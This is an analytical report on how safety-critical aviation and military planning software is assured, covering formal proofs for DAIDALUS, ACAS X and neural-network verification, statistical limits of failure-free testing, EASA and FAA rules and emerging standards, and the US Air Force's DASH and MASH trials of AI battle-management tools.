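NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) helps the remote pilot of a drone stay well clear of other aircraft. It predicts whether two aircraft will come too close and works out which headings, speeds and altitudes would prevent this. NASA researchers proved its core algorithms correct in PVS, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

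The proof needs an exact definition of "well clear". The US standard for larger drones uses time as well as distance. With s and v again standing for relative position and velocity, the software calculates

τ = (D² − s·s)/(s·v)

where D is 4,000 feet, or 0.66 nautical miles, and τ is roughly the time left before the aircraft are close. The drone is no longer well clear if the two are within 450 feet vertically and either of these is true:

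- They are already within D horizontally.
- They are on course to pass within D, and τ is between 0 and 35 seconds.

Two aircraft closing head-on at 400 knots reach this limit when they are 4 miles apart. At 100 knots they reach it at 1.3 miles.

The proofs establish that the algorithm applies the definition correctly to every possible pair of positions and velocities, which testing could not do. But they assume that the sensors report the true positions and velocities, that the other aircraft holds its course and speed, and that the drone can turn and climb as its settings describe. They also leave out the remote pilot, who may notice the warning late or have a slow radio link.

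A small sensor error can prevent a needed warning. Suppose a drone and another aircraft are four miles apart and on course to pass 3,500 feet from each other. If the drone's radar misjudges the direction of their relative motion by two degrees, the predicted miss distance changes by about 850 feet. The software may then calculate 4,350 feet and give no warning, even though its calculation is correct for the data it received. In 2018 Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle published a way for DAIDALUS to account for sensor uncertainty.

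The proof also can't cover data that another program supplies. *GURU* (2026) describes an experiment in which DAIDALUS guided a simulated aircraft around falling debris, with protection thresholds of 2 km horizontally and 500 metres vertically. The surrounding software had to represent each fragment as another aircraft, forecast its path and apply the guidance to the simulated aircraft's path. If that software had left out a fragment, DAIDALUS could not have accounted for it.

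Proving an algorithm correct also doesn't prove that the code running it is correct. Proofs usually use exact real numbers, while computers round them. NASA compared its working code's outputs with the formal model's on test cases, which is good evidence but not a proof. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) goes further for a run-time monitor that detects well-clear violations, using a tool called CopilotVerifier to check that the monitor's compiled code behaves as its specification requires.

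### The ACAS X proofs

ACAS X is the FAA's successor to TCAS II. Its designers had a computer work out the best advisory for a huge number of situations and store the results in a table. The table is too large to review by hand, so other researchers set out to prove where its advice would be safe.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives their first safety theorem in essentially this form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

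L is the region in which a pilot who follows the current advisory will avoid a collision without needing another one. "Init" stands for a few simple starting conditions. The square brackets contain a loop that can repeat any number of times. On each pass, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies L or keeps the old one ("skip"), the pilot accelerates up or down, and both aircraft move. By the theorem, an encounter that starts in L never ends in a collision.

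The size of L depends on what the researchers assume about the pilot. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 12 seconds from passing, and one pilot is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. Researchers commonly assume that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and that the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft then gains about 136 feet before the two pass, which is enough to avoid a near mid-air collision (coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally). If the pilot takes 8 seconds to respond, the aircraft gains only 61 feet, so the same instruction is no longer safe.

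If the other aircraft starts climbing at just 300 feet a minute, the 136-foot gap shrinks to 76 feet. The early proofs assumed that the other aircraft would not change its vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes this assumption by treating the encounter as a two-player game. It identifies conditions under which one aircraft always has a manoeuvre that will prevent a collision if the pilot flies it, whatever the other aircraft does within the model's limits.

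The theorem describes a system whose advisories all satisfy L, but it doesn't establish that ACAS X is such a system. Jeannin and colleagues, who published the first of these proofs in 2015, therefore compared their safe region with the advice from a version of ACAS X then in development, and found cases where the advice fell outside the region. These cases would not necessarily have ended in a collision, since a stronger advisory might have followed in time, but they gave the developers specific encounters to investigate.

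To make that comparison, the researchers needed a formula that a computer could evaluate quickly. The original definition of L refers to every future moment, so they also wrote an explicit version and proved that the two are equivalent.

A developer of planning aids could follow the same two steps, first proving which plans are safe in a simplified model and then testing the aid's actual plans against that set. This can expose bad advice even if nobody can explain how the aid produced it.

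### Reluplex and neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can advise turns. Its table took up so much memory that researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce a prototype of it. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories.

Nobody can test every input to a network like this. As *DeepSafe* (2017) notes, developers train and test networks on finite sets of examples and expect them to do well on new inputs. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can prove a property for a whole range of inputs at once. For instance, it can check that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

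Each network has 300 units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off"). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the rest is linear arithmetic, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex chooses whether a unit is on or off only when the calculation requires it, and so avoids most of the combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that this made it possible to verify networks ten times larger than before.

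The solver returns a proof or a counterexample if it finishes in time. In one test, it found an encounter in which the aircraft were well separated vertically, but the network switched from advising a weak left turn to advising a different turn. It should have kept the original advisory or cleared it.

Such a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to check. It also covers one decision at a time, while a real encounter involves a series of decisions that each affect the next. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) addresses the latter problem by studying the software together with the aircraft it guides. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results are slightly less certain than those of a PVS proof.

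Newer solvers can handle larger networks, but a language model has billions of parameters, and its input can be any text. It is more practical to prove properties of the checker that screens the model's plans.

Testers also can't rely on code coverage to judge how thoroughly they have tested a neural network. For conventional flight software, they record which parts of the code their tests have exercised and keep testing until they have covered all of it. In a neural network, nearly every unit takes part in every calculation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100 percent coverage.

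### Simulated encounters

An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. Researchers build one from radar recordings by measuring how often aircraft in each kind of airspace fly at particular speeds, turn, climb and descend. A computer then generates thousands or millions of random encounters with the same patterns.

Researchers simulate each encounter with and without the safety system. The risk ratio is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it. If there are 2,000 near mid-air collisions without the system and 100 with it, the risk ratio is 0.05. The system may have caused some of those 100 by moving an aircraft out of a safe path, so researchers need to count these separately.

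Simulation saves time because it skips the uneventful hours. Suppose an aircraft has a risky encounter once every 1,000 hours, and the target is no more than one failure in ten million hours. To meet the target, the system must fail in no more than one of every 10,000 encounters. Testers can simulate enough encounters in a day to check this.

However, the estimate depends on the encounter model. If dangerous encounters are twice as common in reality as in the model, the true failure rate per hour is twice the estimate. A planning aid can also change the traffic. If it sends flights around storms by a new route, it will create crossings that aren't in the old radar recordings.

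For some aircraft there is little traffic to record. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology and its regulatory acceptance, cites a 2019 encounter model for air taxis that researchers based on expert preferences. This is a reasonable start, but it tests the system against encounters that experts expect, and they may not have thought of the one that causes an accident.

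The review also cites adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program searches for likely sequences of events that make a system fail. A related method compares two systems by looking for encounters that only one handles safely. These searches find failures much faster than random sampling. But they concentrate on bad cases, so the share of runs that fail doesn't measure how often the system would fail in service.

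### Recorded and live traffic

Testers can replay recorded traffic instead of inventing encounters. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) mentions automated tests that a NASA group built for AutoResolver, a program that predicts losses of separation and proposes ways to avoid them. Tests like these can run one day's recorded traffic through every new version of an aid.

Recorded traffic is hard to test an aid against because controllers had already dealt with the conflicts in it. Suppose an aid warns that two aircraft will pass three miles apart, and the recording shows them passing at eight. The warning may have been false, or a controller may have turned one of the aircraft. To find out, researchers have to estimate where the aircraft would have gone without the controller's instruction. The further ahead the aid predicts, the more instructions they have to remove.

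Proposed solutions are even harder to test. Once an aid changes an aircraft's path, the rest of the recording no longer reliably shows what would have happened, because controllers and pilots would have responded to the new path. A simulator has to model the traffic from that point on.

Shadow mode has the same problem, but it can expose faults that don't appear in a tidy recording, such as late messages, missing flight plans and a data feed that fails overnight. It also shows how many alerts the aid would produce on a normal shift, though not what people would do with them. A shadow trial of a few months will also contain few of the rare events that matter most.

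### How many clean hours are enough

Suppose an aid fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Twenty clean plans, a plausible number for a small trial, rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent.

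Aviation engineers grade software from A to E by the worst effect its failure could have, with E for software that has no effect on safety. The table shows these grades next to the failure rates that regulators commonly accept for aircraft systems.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Accepted failures per flight hour | Clean hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
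| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

An aid running day and night at all 22 of the FAA's en route centres would need about 156 years to collect 30 million hours. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

Developers could reach the total sooner by counting flight hours, but this would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. An aid that monitored 3,000 aircraft at a time would accumulate 30 million flight hours in about 14 months. Those aircraft are not independent trials, because they share the same software, weather forecast and data feed, and one fault could affect hundreds of them at once.

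The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the aid, because a million hours without a violation in good weather provide little evidence that the aid will keep the rules in a thunderstorm.

Nobody can log enough failure-free hours to prove that critical software is safe, so regulators require a disciplined development process instead, with written requirements, reviews and tests that become more demanding from level D to level A. The process makes errors less likely but doesn't measure how often the finished software will fail.

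### What an update does to the evidence

The n in 3/n counts trials of one particular system, so the hours a neural network ran without a violation before retraining don't count toward n for the retrained network. Engineers can trace what a change to conventional software affects and retest those parts. Retraining, however, can change nearly all of a network's internal numbers at once, and a network that does better on average may do worse in a situation that the old one handled well.

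Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate an operator can demonstrate from operating experience. If an aid collects 10,000 hours a month and its supplier replaces the model every three months, no version gets past 30,000 hours, so the operator can never show a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours this way. A company that builds an aid on somebody else's language model may not control when the model changes.

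When an aid's model is replaced, testers can run the same simulated encounters on the new one overnight. A proof about a separate checker still holds if the checker, its rules and the format of its inputs stay the same. This is a strong practical reason to keep the safety rules out of the model.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), even a change to the hardware or software that runs a trained model requires an analysis of which evidence the developer must redo, so approval doesn't carry over automatically. The FAA will at first approve only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

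### European rules

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026), in a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, lists four levels:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person who decides.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention.

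A planning aid that leaves every decision to a person would normally be Level 1, but EASA's guidance for that level still covers the quality of training data, performance on unfamiliar inputs, and explanations that users can understand. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA will not at first accept machine learning in software at levels A or B.

The guidance is not yet a full set of binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and should eventually extend to aviation domains the act does not name. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each domain. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work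 but not the second.

In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Comments closed on 12 August. *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk systems and extended key compliance deadlines by up to two years.

### American rules

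The FAA has started with individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles and priorities but no detailed rules for approval. No later version appears to be public. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the agency believed that aviation lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA gave no dates for AI milestones, whereas EASA's roadmap forecasts autonomous airliners around 2050.

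Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace tool that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, is a good example of how the FAA treats advisory tools. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk first case and put it at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins had to document the conditions in which the network would work, its training data and its test results. The FAA then accepted a method for showing compliance.

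The tool's advisory role therefore put it in an easier category, but Collins still had to meet all of that category's requirements. A pilot can also check a suggested altitude against the fuel figures and needs a clearance before climbing to it. A tool that shows a controller which pairs of aircraft need no attention would be harder to justify at level D.

The FAA's process for aircraft equipment doesn't automatically apply to the software it uses on the ground. A policy dated 26 August from the FAA's parent, the Department of Transportation (2026), covers AI used by the department's own staff but not by the companies it regulates. Oversight increases with how often staff use a tool and how much effect it has. The policy delegates authority to approve FAA uses in line with the FAA's independent legal powers, so the FAA could both operate and approve a tool such as SMART.

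The policy also requires the department to keep a generative model's prompts and outputs for seven days and then destroy them, although staff must first move any official records into a proper archive. If a controller waited ten days to report a bad recommendation, investigators might have no copy of the model's prompt. EASA's guidance, by contrast, calls for recording that supports accident investigations.

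*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### The joint industry standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a shared standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Regulators in both places could accept it as a way to meet their rules, as they already accept one for conventional flight software.

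The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a target of June 2026 and reported that a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will cover only models trained on labelled examples before deployment and fixed afterwards. It will go no higher than level C or the equivalent levels for ground systems. It excludes reinforcement learning, so it won't cover most of the learned separation agents researchers have tested, or language models tuned with rewards. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

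Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants the standard in time for its own rulemaking, while the FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, including the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Such requirements are the better test for a planning aid, because a well-documented process can still produce a model that gives bad advice near a boundary.

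### Military rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main US policy on autonomy and human judgement in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapon systems must be tested realistically against adversaries who adapt. Changes made after the initial operational tests need further testing to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features, and some may require a new test of the whole system.

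The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover software that schedules tankers or loads cargo, even if a mistake could kill an aircrew. The department's general AI principles still call for testing throughout a system's life, but include none of the directive's detailed procedures.

Aids that help plan attacks are harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that prioritises targets for an operator to choose from. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that it is unclear how to classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. A developer could describe the same software as part of a weapon or as a staff planning tool, and the choice would determine how much testing the directive requires.

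The rules may change. In June, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on a presidential order to speed up the military's use of AI. According to Just Security, the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated version by early December.

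The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, approved in June, would put more of these requirements into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would require covered systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and would require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check the systems under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the law covered planning aids, the repository would be especially useful for them, because there is usually no public record when a planner catches a bad route.

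### Does human review justify lighter checks?

Developers of advisory tools argue that these tools need less assurance than tools that act by themselves, because a person reviews every output. This is reasonable, since a software error is less likely to cause harm if an experienced dispatcher can spot a bad route and reject it. Requiring level A evidence for every suggestion would also keep useful tools out of service, including some that would make flying safer.

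The opposing argument is that the reviewer then becomes part of the safety system, and somebody should have to show that the review works. Suppose operations can tolerate one harmful plan in ten million, and the aid produces one in 1,000. The reviewer can then miss at most one bad plan in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence would require testers to plant 30,000 errors among the plans and reviewers to catch every one. At 50 planted errors a day, the test would take 600 working days, and reviewers who saw that many errors would not behave as they do in normal work.

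If the tolerable rate is one harmful plan in 100,000 and the aid produces one in 10,000, the reviewer has to catch nine in ten of them. Testers could demonstrate this by planting about 30 errors and confirming that the reviewer catches them all. Human review can therefore justify a modest reduction in the assurance required of the aid, but nobody is likely to show that it can make up for an unreliable one.

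How much a review catches depends on what the reviewer can see. At Birmingham, two pilots checked their take-off settings independently but used the same wrong load sheet. Reviewers also tend to miss the most plausible errors, which may be the ones a well-trained model makes. When an aid fails to report a conflict, the reviewer may have no output to check.

EASA's September paper offers a more useful test than whether a tool is called "advisory". A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. On this test, a language model that drafts routes could have lighter assurance if a proven checker tested every route for conflicts, fuel and closed airspace, but it would need much more if its only safeguard were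 a planner with one minute to read the result.

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Yet the first issue of the joint standard leaves out human factors, and EUROCAE's separate report on them is still a draft. Developers could therefore follow the standard without measuring whether anyone catches the model's mistakes. Until they have measured this with the people, time limits and data involved, the cautious course is to assure the aid as if nobody will review its plans.

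## Testing military planning tools with human planners

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run trials in Las Vegas that compare battle managers working alone with battle managers using new planning software. Most of the trials are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, programmers from several companies spend about two weeks writing and adjusting their tools in the same building as the people who use them. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which experiments with command software, hosts the trials.

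The tasks in the trials come from the Air Force's Transformational Model. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management.

The trials have covered three of those 13. Suppose a radar picks up a missile launcher near a route that friendly aircraft will soon use. A battle manager first works out the options for dealing with it, such as watching or destroying it. If they choose to destroy it, they pick an aircraft and a weapon. Then they build a course of action by adding whatever else the attack needs, such as a tanker and an aircraft to jam enemy radars.

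### DASH-1

The first trial, in April 2025, covered the first of these decisions. Four companies and a team of military coders built tools for US and Canadian battle managers. According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the software had to recommend actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, within limits such as the rules of engagement. The actions included rescue and resupply as well as attack.

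The battle managers worked through one combat scenario with their usual tools and then another with the new software. With the software, their decisions took a seventh of the time on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the managers had without it, and produced three times as many valid solutions. The number of valid solutions per problem therefore rose by less than half, and most of the gain came from responding to more problems.

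Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Air Force team behind the trials, said the software's errors were "on par with human error". Henley gives no error rate for the software or for humans.

The battle managers used the software in the second run, after practising on the first scenario, which may have made the software look more effective than it was. The scenarios were similar but not identical, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The battle managers therefore couldn't reuse their answers, but they could still get better at the task. If half the crews had started with the software, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

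### DASH-2

In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools for matching weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute simulations in which battle managers received many orders at once. For each order, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from it. One battle manager said the job had taken about ten minutes without the software.

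The best-known result comes from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who told reporters that the software produced 10 courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's options were not viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather, even though cloud can hide a target's heat from the sensor.

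Claude described the errors as subtle, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such errors take more expertise to catch. Anyone would notice a plan that sent a cargo aircraft to shoot down a fighter, but to notice the infrared error, a battle manager has to remember how the weapon finds its target and check the weather at the target. Claude said two weeks had been too short to build in all the checks.

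The software lacked a hard constraint, to use a term from other planning aids. A separate checker could have rejected the infrared weapon if it had data on the sensor type and the cloud cover over the target.

The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. It says the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true, because people under pressure also make plans that don't work. According to a fuller statement quoted by DefenseScoop, both percentages apply to one company's tool. The higher figure is an estimate of what that tool would have scored after the adjustment.

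If the estimate is right, a single fault caused about two-thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations. The developers could therefore fix most of the problem by correcting that fault, but it also means that one fault can make many recommendations wrong.

Software that is as accurate as human planners but produces 30 times as many options also makes 30 times as many mistakes. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 percent of a tool's solutions were valid, more than 1,800 would be invalid, though the Air Force hasn't said whether the tool that scored 70 percent was one of these two.

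The tools also suggested equipment that the battle managers knew little about. The simulations included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool that suggests the satellite could help him a lot, but he is less likely to notice if the satellite can't do the job.

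### DASH-3

The third trial, in September 2025, tested the planning of whole courses of action. Six companies and a military team again built the tools, and British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

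Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent for people working without the tools. People took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, while the software needed less than one minute and accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes.

The organisers also watched for hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs from a language model, and saw none. The tools worked from a fixed set of documents and data, which usually makes hallucinations less likely.

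The simulation couldn't fully model weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves. This tests whether a crew can change a plan when an airfield closes, but hardly tests whether the software checks for cloud before it picks an infrared weapon. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, acknowledged in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather may be difficult to program for.

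### Comparing 97 percent with 48 percent

Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, gave Breaking Defense reasons to treat the comparison with caution. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most participants had experience in air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare equipment. Battle managers planning an ordinary air mission might score well above 48 percent.

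The data were unfamiliar too. Real performance figures for weapons are classified, and it can take months to get new software approved for classified networks, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets beforehand. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read, but "the computer does not forget", as Ohlund put it. A simple search tool might have reduced this disadvantage without generating any plans, but the published results don't include a group that had one.

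The company with the best tool had also prepared its data unusually well. Its developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. The 97 percent score therefore reflects both the tool and that preparation. In a real operation, new data would keep arriving from many systems, and somebody would have to clean it before the software could use it.

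Picking the best of several tools also raises the score. Suppose six tools each produce viable plans 85 percent of the time, and reviewers score 30 plans from each. The highest of the six scores will average about 93 percent through luck alone. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind each percentage. A score of 29 out of 30 would round to 97 percent, but a tool that fails 15 percent of the time would do at least that well in about one of every 20 such tests.

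It is unclear from the official account whether the reviewers knew which plans came from software. A reviewer who knew might be stricter or more lenient with those plans. "Viable" means only that a plan would work, and such a plan could still expose a tanker crew to more danger than a commander would accept.

Even with these reservations, luck is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap unless reviewers scored very few plans. The problems were new to the software too, and the Air Force chose them because it expects future wars to require this kind of planning across several services. The trial is good evidence that a tool with clean data can beat stressed people at an unfamiliar task, but much weaker evidence that it would have the same advantage over experienced planners doing familiar work with messy data.

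Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the model, so a good score there doesn't show that a tool could produce a finished plan.

### MASH and the July 2026 trial

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions in a larger trial called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added the supporting forces (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Six companies and a military team built the tools. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different teams' products, and operators saw the same kind of screen whichever products were running.

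Space Force personnel took part alongside Air Force battle managers. As expert evaluators, the operators also looked for limits in the software's logic and reported them to developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement can improve a tool quickly, but operators who have spent two weeks helping to build it may judge it less impartially than others would.

Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before. With the software, they completed five or six in that time. Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week, but Henley gives no viability score. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and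 the first trends showed faster decisions. No full results appear to be public.

A viability score would be especially useful for linked tools because their errors can add up. If three linked tools are each right 97 percent of the time and none catches another's mistakes, the whole chain is right about 91 percent of the time. That falls to 73 percent if each tool is right 90 percent of the time, and to 34 percent if each is right 70 percent of the time.

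An early mistake can also be hard to see in the finished plan. If the first tool wrongly recommends destroying a launcher that the commander wanted to watch, the second may still choose an excellent weapon and the third may give it excellent support. Later tools could catch some errors, for example by finding that no available aircraft can carry out an action, so the real figures might be better than these.

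In the next DASH trial, in July 2026, the tools again recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action (Henley, 2026, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*). A Space Force officer led the crew. The scenarios included geographic and logistical problems, and rules of engagement that changed during the run. Research laboratory software let operators and developers see measurements of each run as it happened.

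Henley does not quote any of those measurements. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These will be more realistic but harder to score, because two experienced reviewers may disagree about whether a risky plan is acceptable.

### How much time the software saves

The published speed gains range from fivefold to 400-fold, largely because they time different things.

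| Trial | Work timed | Without software | With software | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | A team's average decision | Not published | Not published | 7 |
| DASH-2 | Generating a set of options | 16 minutes for 3 | 8 seconds for 10 | 120 |
| DASH-2 | Generating each option in the set | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |
| DASH-3 | Generating courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | At least 19 |
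| MASH | Completing a tasking | 50 to 60 minutes | About 10 minutes | 5 or 6 |

Some official figures don't match these. Ohlund said the DASH-2 software was 16 times faster, and that the DASH-3 tools were "up to 90% faster", which would normally mean ten times faster. He may have been averaging over several tools or including some of the operators' time.

The gains were smallest in DASH-1 and MASH, which measured a person and the software completing the work together. If the MASH tools generated options in seconds, as the DASH-2 tools did, people spent most of the remaining ten minutes reading, choosing and coordinating. In that case, making the software ten times faster would save little time. Making plans easier to check could save more.

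### The review burden

The number of plans a reviewer has to check depends on how many options the software offers and how often they are wrong. If v is the share of options that are viable and errors are independent, the chance that a set of n options contains at least one bad one is

1 − vⁿ

| Share of options that are viable | Chance of at least one bad option in ten | Average number of bad options in ten |
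|---|---|---|
| 97% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 65% | 1 |
| 70% | 97% | 3 |

Even at DASH-3's best score, about one in four sets of ten plans contains at least one that won't work. Human planners also do poorly on this measure. About 48 percent of their plans are viable, so a set of three contains at least one unworkable plan 89 percent of the time.

A tool's errors are often correlated. Suppose a tool offers ten infrared weapons for every target and doesn't account for cloud. If 30 percent of the targets are under cloud, all ten options fail for those targets and all ten work for the rest. The tool's average viability is 70 percent, but when one option fails, the battle manager can't solve the problem by moving down the list. If the errors were independent and equally frequent, all ten options would fail for only about six targets in a million.

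The fastest DASH-2 tools generated 6,000 options in one hour, more than anyone could review. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take 50 hours. Each problem had about 300 options, which would take two and a half hours to read.

Ranking makes reviewing the options manageable. Reading the top three for each of 20 problems would take 30 minutes, while reading the top ten would take 100, longer than the hour the software needed. A battle manager could also pick one plan and check it properly. In DASH-3, people working alone needed 19 minutes, so someone who had a plan in one minute could spend five more checking it and still finish in about a third of that time.

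A ranking can push faulty plans to the top. Software that ignores cloud may rate an infrared weapon highly because it looks accurate and is available nearby. The tanker optimiser had a similar fault when its fuel reserve was only a soft constraint. The top option may therefore be wrong more often than the average option, and a tool's overall viability score wouldn't reveal this. Reviewers could check for this by scoring the top-ranked plans separately.

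Ranking also determines which options people never see. Ohlund described this to SIGNAL Media as the difference between a human "in the loop", who helps create the options, and a human "on the loop", who makes final decisions after the computer has sorted and prioritised them. Being "on the loop" is faster, but the person has less chance to notice that a good option is missing.

A rule checker could do much of the first review by testing thousands of options for fuel, weapon range, closed airspace and weather, and discarding those that break a rule before a person sees them. Battle managers could then spend their time on matters that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an attack fits the commander's intent. The checker should also show them which rule removed an option they expected to see.

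### Workload, trust and accepting bad plans

The most important missing result is how often battle managers in these trials chose a course of action that reviewers judged unworkable. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published that figure, or how often battle managers rejected a good course of action.

Suppose two crews use a tool whose top-ranked option is viable 90 percent of the time. The first crew always accepts that option, so one in ten of its plans fails. The second catches nine in ten of the bad plans and replaces each with a good one, so only one in 100 fails. A report that gave only the tool's speed and viability would not show this difference.

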